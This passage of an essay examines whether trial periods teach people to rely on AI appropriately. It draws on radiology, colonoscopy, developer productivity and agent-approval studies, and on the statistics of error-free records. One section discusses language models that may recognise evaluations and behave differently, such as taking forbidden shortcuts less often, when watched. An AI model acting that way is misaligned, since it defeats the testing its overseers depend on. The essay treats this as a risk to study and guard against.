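On an 11-question test about the system's abilities, the average score rose from 5.7 to 8.6 after the tutorial, but practice on seven scans, which is very little, did not raise it significantly further. Yet in 75 of 140 assessments, seeing the system's advice made radiologists more sure that they had found the right nodules, and it made them less sure in only 7. Ewals and colleagues think the system gave the radiologists a sense of safety whether or not they agreed with it. Some of that confidence was warranted, since the advice raised the number of correct follow-up recommendations from 94 to 100.

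Unexpectedly, trust fell among the radiologists who saw the explanations, some of whom had noticed that the system gave different cancer risks to nodules with similar descriptions. Ewals and colleagues suggest that this loss of trust may have been appropriate. If so, the explanations supplied some of the feedback that practice alone did not. But two experts had written the descriptions by hand, and the system might have been responding to real differences that the experts did not list, in which case the loss of trust may have been unwarranted.

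Sometimes people get plenty of feedback, but not the kind they need to judge whether AI helps them. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Dubach (2026) describes the difference between the developers' later belief and the measured result as a 39-point perception gap. The developers knew whether their code worked and how long they had spent on it, but they could not see how long the same task would have taken without AI.

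The slowdown is now out of date. In a follow-up that METR began in August 2025, AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits. Neither estimate rules out no effect, but the true benefit was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. One developer who struggled to work without AI compared it to crossing a city on foot after becoming "more used to taking an Uber". That developer had formed a habit of relying on AI, but the reliance may still be warranted, since AI probably does save time.

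Developers who now say that AI speeds them up are therefore probably right, but those who said so in the first trial were wrong. Since people made the same claim in both periods, the claim is poor evidence of a benefit. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, and METR suspects that they had its earlier findings in mind.

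Developers may still know something about which tasks suit the tools. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed data from the follow-up and estimated that AI made developers 6% faster overall and 12% faster on tasks where they had predicted a substantial benefit. A person could misjudge how much a tool helps on average and still know when to use it, which is closer to what users are meant to learn from a trial period.

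### First impressions

In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, adults relied heavily on a model's advice from the start, and experience mainly reduced that reliance when the model was often wrong. People who recommend a trial period tend to imagine almost the opposite, a cautious user who grows more confident as the system proves itself. Participants received feedback on advice from either a newer model or another person. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, they switched to the model's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time. After four conversations in which the model had always been right, it persuaded 90% of people, which was not a significant increase in the researchers' planned test. After four in which it had been right only half the time, it persuaded 55%.

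Participants in this experiment therefore learned mostly about the model's faults. Users who see no faults during a trial may finish it with roughly the trust they started with. Their good experience would then only have confirmed trust that came from elsewhere, perhaps from an advertisement or from using a different system.

The timing of mistakes can also matter. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (2024), Kahr and colleagues gave people AI advice on 14 legal cases and varied when the AI made a mistake. Trust fell after both early and late mistakes and soon recovered, but reliance dropped significantly only after early ones. If two dermatologists tried the same program, the one who saw its worst mistake in the first week might use it less for months.

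### Complacency

A user can know that a system makes mistakes and still stop looking for them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, supervise it differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among people who have used it for about 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. These experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users.

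Anthropic interprets the pattern as people no longer approving every step and instead intervening when something goes wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that the agent asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may simply have changed a setting they never liked. People who distrusted the agent had also probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. The higher rate of interruptions is encouraging because it suggests that experienced users are still paying attention, but it doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

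Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports more direct evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers to do programming work with the agent, which asked their permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. This was another form of the intervention test, and people became worse at it with practice. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when they had already answered 50 or more requests.

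These figures warrant caution for three reasons. Anthropic published them to support replacing human approval with its own automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. People who approve everything without reading it also reach their fiftieth request sooner than careful people, which could explain some of the decline.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of these requests. That is not careless in itself, because most commands are harmless and checking is less useful when errors are rare. But when the agent shows users a plan for the whole task, they reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic does not establish why, but a plan probably gives people more to think about, whereas the individual requests become repetitive.

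### Losing the skill to check

People who practise with a system can also get less practice working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. Doctors there still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. The doctors were experienced, so they had already learned the skill.

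The study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Still, a fall of 6 percentage points within three months is worrying, because a trial period could easily last that long. If the fall reflects a loss of skill, a doctor could finish her trial more comfortable with a program and less able to catch its mistakes.

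The conversations that Jones and colleagues studied suggest another way this could do harm. Among people who were 90% confident in their own answer, the model was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued against it. Among people who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. A doctor who becomes less sure of her own readings might therefore lose some of her ability to tell good advice from bad. Knowledge of the subject was not enough to protect people, since those who rated themselves as experts were no harder to persuade, though those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder.

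### Feedback and planted errors

Defenders of trial periods can reply that all this is evidence against unsupervised practice, and that a well-designed trial would prevent most of these problems. Prompt feedback is the remedy with the best evidence, and a hospital could provide it by using old cases with known outcomes.

But the benefits of feedback are limited. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students whose model had been wrong four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. They still switched to its answer 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the model still had considerable influence. Students also could not tell whether the model was making honest mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them.

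Feedback in these experiments also taught people only whether to believe the model in general, because nothing about the questions would have helped them predict which answers it would get wrong. This led to errors in the third experiment, where students who had learned from feedback that the model was reliable gave up a correct answer 67% of the time when its argument finally supported a wrong one.

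Planted errors are a remedy for complacency. Airport software already adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage, and screeners find out immediately whether they missed one. A hospital could slip wrong answers into a program's output during staff training and reveal them before anyone acted on them. Anthropic's fake commands could serve the same purpose if testers learned afterwards what they had approved.

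In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system with help from an automated aid. Students who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told it could fail, but they still did not check everything they should have. Seeing an aid fail seems to have more effect than a warning, though probably not enough for a hospital to rely on such training alone.

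### Deciding first

A doctor who must commit to a diagnosis before seeing the program's answer has to think about the case. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think before they used an AI's advice, including one in which they decided first. These designs reduced over-reliance, although people liked them less.

However, users who decide before consulting a system may still learn little until they find out whether they or the system was right. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues all recorded their own answers before using the model, and without feedback nearly nine in ten gave up the answer they were least sure of. The Dutch radiologists also made their own assessments first, and their understanding of the system did not improve as they used it.

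The doctors in Poland regularly worked entirely without AI, and their detection rate fell anyway. Working without AI might still help doctors keep their skills, but perhaps those in Poland needed to do so more often, or to get feedback on what they missed.

### Tutorials and debugging exercises

Nearly all of the improvement in the radiologists' understanding came from a short tutorial with three example scans, and the passive version worked about as well as the one with questions. A hospital would be mistaken to make its doctors learn by trial and error what someone could tell them in a few minutes. But the experiment does not show that the tutorial improved their decisions, because every radiologist took one and there was no comparison group.

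An exercise that sounds closer to a good trial period did not work. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had 234 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right about eight reviews in ten. Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants did eight debugging exercises. In each one, they said whether the AI's advice was right, corrected the highlighted words meant to explain it, and then received feedback. A control group saw the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks.

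| Result for people who did the exercises | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after starting out wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 64% | 61% |
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |

People ended up rejecting more good advice without getting better at resisting bad advice. He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses made them underrate it. Training people on a concentrated set of mistakes carries that risk, and the AI was wrong in half of the exercises, compared with a fifth of the ordinary tasks. But participants had underrated the AI from the start, guessing that it was right about six reviews in ten. The changes in their reliance also did not differ significantly from those in the control group, so tiredness may explain some of the decline.

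Participants may also have had little to learn from the exercises. In one piece of feedback, they read that the word "the", which the AI had treated as a sign of a fake review, was only somewhat indicative of one. Nobody could use this to predict the AI's next mistake. Showing people a system's errors is likely to help them rely on it selectively only if they can recognise something the errors have in common.

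Participants misjudged themselves as well as the AI. On average, they thought they got more answers right with its help than it would have got alone, but they actually got considerably fewer. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) concludes from a series of experiments that misjudging an AI's competence can cause over-reliance and misjudging one's own can cause under-reliance. A doctor therefore needs to learn her own error rate during a trial too. The hospital could easily calculate it from the diagnoses she recorded before seeing the program's.

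### When practice has improved reliance

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal and colleagues tested whether people can learn when an AI fails. Participants played a game in which they could accept an AI's recommendation about an object on an assembly line or deal with the object themselves. They found out immediately whether the AI had been right, and they lost money if they accepted a mistake. They did better when the AI's mistakes followed a simple pattern in a few visible features, such as colour and shape, and when the AI failed every time the pattern appeared rather than only sometimes.

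The mole program's trouble with hair is one of the easier patterns to learn, because a dermatologist can see the hair before she decides. Practice would help her much less if the program made mistakes on moles that looked like any others.

So practice has improved appropriate reliance when people could recognise the cases in which a system failed and learned promptly about its mistakes. Practice also has to leave them able to do something better than follow the AI in those cases. Knowing that hair confuses the program doesn't help the dermatologist if she has lost the skill to judge those moles herself.

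The experiments in which people learned from practice lasted no more than a week, and most took less than an hour. Anthropic's usage data cover much longer experience, but they show only how often people approved and interrupted an agent, not whether those decisions were right. A hospital could fill some of this gap during its own trial by giving each doctor a similar mixture of old cases at the beginning and the end. It could then check whether she had changed how often she followed the program when it was right and when it was wrong.

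## What a good record during a trial does and does not show

Suppose a dermatologist has learned everything she could from a trial. She knows the program is less reliable on hairy moles, so she judges those herself. She follows the program on the rest, and it has been right about the last 300. The hospital called patients back to check the moles she had left alone. Any remaining doubt is about how well 300 correct results predict the next one.

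### How much a clean run can rule out

Let p be the program's true failure rate, and suppose the cases are independent, so that a mistake about one mole makes a mistake about another no more or less likely. The chance of getting through n cases without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. By the usual standard, a clean run rules out any failure rate that would have allowed such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is

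p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than about 30 cases, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons, some of whom claimed that no patient had died in their series of operations. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

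| Clean cases | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance that a system failing once in 500 cases gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 97% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 89% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 55% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

After 300 cases without a mistake, the program could still be wrong about as many as one mole in 100. In a clinic that sees 5,000 moles a year, that would mean 50 mistakes. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake, or nearly three years for a doctor who sees 20 moles a week. A perfect record is not much stronger evidence than a record with one mistake in the 300, which would have raised the limit only from 1% to about 1.6%.

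The upper limit on the error rate is much higher for small groups. If 15 of the 300 moles were melanomas and the program caught them all, it could still be missing up to 18% of melanomas. The limit is also 18% if 15 of the moles were under fingernails and the program judged them all correctly. A doctor examining another mole under a fingernail might wonder whether the 1% or the 18% limit applies. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, raises the choice of group as a problem for computational reliabilism. People can measure reliability for the whole population, a local community or patients with one disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these.

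This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true failure rate is below the limit. That chance also depends on what people knew before the trial, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for combining such knowledge with the clean record. Suppose half the programs on the market fail once in 500 cases and the other half once in 10,000. A hospital that picks one at random has a 50% chance of getting the worse kind. After 300 cases without a failure, that chance is still 36%, and after 3,000 it falls to about 0.3%.

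The cases in a trial are seldom completely independent either. If the 300 moles came from 60 patients, and the program tends to be either right or wrong about all of a patient's moles, the hospital effectively has closer to 60 cases, and the limit is nearly 5%. Equipment can have a similar effect. A program that needs good lighting might never fail on photographs from one well-lit room, no matter how many the hospital takes there.

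### When the patients or the equipment change

The formula applies to future cases only if they are like the ones in the trial. Shen distinguishes estimation from inference. People can estimate when they can test a model on plenty of cases like those it will face, and must infer when they can't. The 1% limit is an estimate for moles like the 300 in the trial. Anything the dermatologist concludes about another clinic, or about her own clinic after it buys a new camera, is an inference.

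Cases can change for reasons unrelated to the program. Hatherley's examples include a hospital replacing its record-keeping software, wealthier people moving into the area, and a celebrity's diagnosis sending many more people to their doctors with the same worry.

Epic's original sepsis model is a well-documented case of a model doing worse at new sites. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that a model scores a patient who has the condition higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, 2026) combined three independent studies with more than 900,000 patients and found an average of 0.65. Results at single hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's reported range.

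The new patients may not have been the only reason. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor may have contributed. A model that responds to an antibiotic order is partly detecting a doctor's existing suspicion of infection.

Other models have performed better at new hospitals. Epic's deterioration index, which many hospitals adopted early in the pandemic, averaged 0.79 across the studies Patel and colleagues combined, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. But individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, and a hospital could not have known where in that range it would fall without running its own test.

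The drop in performance can also affect one kind of error and not another. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* compared six studies, all of which found lower performance on outside data, though sometimes only slightly. One model found about 85% of true cases both in its original tests and in a new group of older trauma patients, but its false alarm rate rose from 6% to 30%. Doctors who had learned in a trial to take its alarms seriously would have had to trust them less with the new patients.

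### When the system changes

An update can make users' knowledge of a model out of date even if the patients stay the same. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where experts cannot explain why the new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input. The problem is worst for people who know the old version well, because they have the most to unlearn.

The earlier example of the mole program shows how this could happen. The dermatologist was right about 87 moles in 100 because she used her own judgement whenever she saw hair. Now suppose the developer fixes most of the trouble with hair but introduces some new errors elsewhere:

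| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Program right on hairy moles (of 15) | 5 | 14 |
| Program right on other moles (of 85) | 75 | 69 |
| Program right overall | 80 | 83 |
| Dermatologist right, using her old rule | 87 | 81 |

The program has improved, but the dermatologist's results have got worse. She would now do better to follow the program every time, but she can't see that from her screen. Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which the joint performance of people and AI dropped sharply after updates, then recovered as people learned how the new version behaved. Patients who came in during such a recovery would be exposed to more mistakes.

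Hatherley thinks ordinary post hoc explanations cannot solve this problem, because they describe only the current version. A better explanation would show why the new version classifies a mole as harmless when the old one classified a similar mole as cancerous, but researchers have paid little attention to such explanations. Developers could also issue "update cards" listing what has changed. Hatherley doubts these would help much if updates came every few days or if the cards described only general characteristics. In this example, though, a card with the words "now reliable on hairy moles" would have made the dermatologist reconsider her rule.

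Another option is to limit how much an update changes. Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. If the new mole program keeps 71 of the old program's 80 right answers, it scores 89%. A higher score means fewer surprises but usually a smaller improvement. A hospital can calculate the score only for cases where it knows the right answers.

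### When a system may recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and cut pollution only during them. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed this, because the cars ran cleanly in all of them. The formula for a clean run doesn't account for this possibility either. If a system behaves differently under test, even 3,000 clean cases provide little evidence of what it will do afterwards.

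Volkswagen's engineers intended the cars to cheat, but a language model might come to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Developers now discuss this possibility in system cards, their published reports on a new model's abilities and risks, and some cards from 2026 describe signs that models recognise when they are being evaluated. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. The concern is greater for failures such as forbidden shortcuts, which a model might take less often when it seems that someone is checking, than for gaps in knowledge. A model that doesn't know the right dose of a drug will get it wrong whether or not it recognises a test.

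A program that only classifies moles is very unlikely to detect that it is being tested, but the people working with it will know. Nurses may take more careful photographs while the hospital is counting errors, and the program may then become less accurate when the counting stops.

Hospitals can reduce both problems by collecting as much of the record as possible from ordinary work, as silent running already does. Checking a random sample of cases months after the trial ends would also help, especially if staff don't know which cases the hospital will check.

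### Extending the record

Defenders of trial periods can accept these limitations and reply that hospitals can keep collecting evidence after the trial ends. If ten hospitals each had 300 cases without an error, pooling them would lower the upper limit on the error rate to 0.1%. This works only if the hospitals run the same program on similar patients, and an average can hide a hospital where the program does badly. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, therefore calls for results from each site as well as pooled averages.

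Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It did better than the original at all four, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have had to act on any score of 14 or more, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could have waited for a score of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more of its sepsis cases.

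Each of the four hospitals had also adjusted the model to its own past patients, so they were not running exactly the same program. Adjusting a model this way may well make it more accurate locally, but it makes one hospital's record weaker evidence of how well the model will work at another.

Continued monitoring can reveal changes that nobody predicted. If a new camera raised the mole program's failure rate to 2%, a doctor who sees 20 moles a week would encounter a failure about every two and a half weeks. She would recognise it only if she learned the outcome. Ten doctors who pooled their outcomes could notice the change much sooner.

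A system is harder to monitor when it influences the outcomes people use to judge it. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and Wong and colleagues used such orders to identify patients with suspected infection. The model could therefore have looked more accurate partly because doctors acted on its alerts. Sepsis rates did not rise after the new model arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

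A hospital could also run a new 300-case trial after each major update, but a doctor who sees 20 moles a week would need 15 weeks to finish it. If the developer updated the program every three months, each new version would arrive before she had finished testing the last one. A quicker method is to run both versions on old photographs with known biopsy results and show the doctor only the moles where the answer changed. In the example above, she would look at 21 moles and probably notice that 9 of them had hair. If the changes were large or had no obvious pattern, the hospital could have her go back to parallel use.

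Finally, a hospital can limit a system to the cases its record covers. Epic recommends disregarding its new model's scores during a patient's first hour in hospital unless a blood count is available, because the scores vary too much without one. This seems sensible, but between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at the four health systems met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count, so doctors had to recognise them without a usable score. Wong and colleagues also had to leave these patients out of their results, so the model's good record doesn't cover them.

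Similarly, a clinic could avoid using its mole program on moles under fingernails until it had more evidence. It would need 59 of these cases without an error to bring the upper limit on the program's error rate for them down to 5%. If one mole in 20 is under a fingernail, the clinic would have to see about 1,200 moles to collect 59 such cases.

### Whether explanations can show when a record will stop applying

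More testing helps most when people have some idea of what might change. An explanation could give them that idea by showing that a program's success depends on something that will not last.

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

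The likely reason is that 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from patients labelled as having pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH ones. Someone who ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have scored 0.861. A network could therefore do well by recognising the hospital. Another network, trained only to name the hospital, was right about more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospitals.

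Zech and colleagues tested whether pneumonia networks used this by training more of them on samples with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate in the sample (Mount Sinai, NIH) | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9%, 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9%, 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more accurately a patient's risk could be predicted from their hospital, the better the networks did at the familiar hospitals and the worse they did in Indiana. In a trial at Mount Sinai and the NIH, the network with the best record would have been the one that did worst in Indiana.

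A heatmap might have exposed the problem. Radiology technicians place metal markers in the corner of an X-ray, and these often differ between hospitals. If a doctor saw that a pneumonia network was responding to the marker, she would have good reason to doubt that its record applied to a hospital with different markers. Zech and colleagues did produce heatmaps that highlighted the markers, but for the network trained to identify the hospital. These heatmaps show that the markers can be used to identify the hospital, but they don't show that the pneumonia network used them.

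Covering the markers would not have solved the problem either. Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The clue might be something like image compression, which affects the whole picture and would be hard to notice on a heatmap.

In this case the record contained a warning that could be seen without an explanation of the network's decisions. The first network's AUROC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone, both far below the combined 0.931. Anyone who thought to split the results by hospital could have seen that much of the network's success came from telling the hospitals apart. The same problem can arise within a single hospital. Zech and colleagues realised only afterwards that Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department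 used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments apart perfectly.

Explanations would be most valuable if they revealed misleading clues that nobody had thought a model might rely on, but they don't seem to be good at this. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three types of explanation on models built to rely on misleading clues the researchers had chosen. None worked well when the user did not already know what the clue was, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a misleading clue when it did not, which could lead a doctor to dismiss a good trial record by mistake.

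Looking inside the model has its own difficulties. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examined an image-recognition network with 144 attention heads, components that select which parts of an image to use. In 62% of 200 chest X-rays, one head focused on the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text, and largely ignored the lungs. When the researchers erased the corner text, the head's attention tended to shift towards the lungs.

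They then switched off the same head in a version of the network trained to diagnose chest diseases. Only 5% of the diagnoses changed, and they changed about as often for X-rays where the head had concentrated on the corner as for the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components also carry the information from the text, so switching off one head cannot remove it. That is possible, but the result is equally consistent with diagnoses that never depended on the text. As *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out, finding information about a scanner or hospital inside a model doesn't show that the model relies on it. Changing the clue and checking whether the output changes gives stronger evidence.

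Explanations and inspection can still suggest which clue to change. A hospital that learned about the corner text could erase it from 300 X-rays and compare the diagnoses before and after. If many changed, the hospital would know that its record might not apply to a clinic that labels X-rays differently. If none changed, then by the formula for a clean run, erasing the text would probably change no more than about 1% of diagnoses on similar X-rays.
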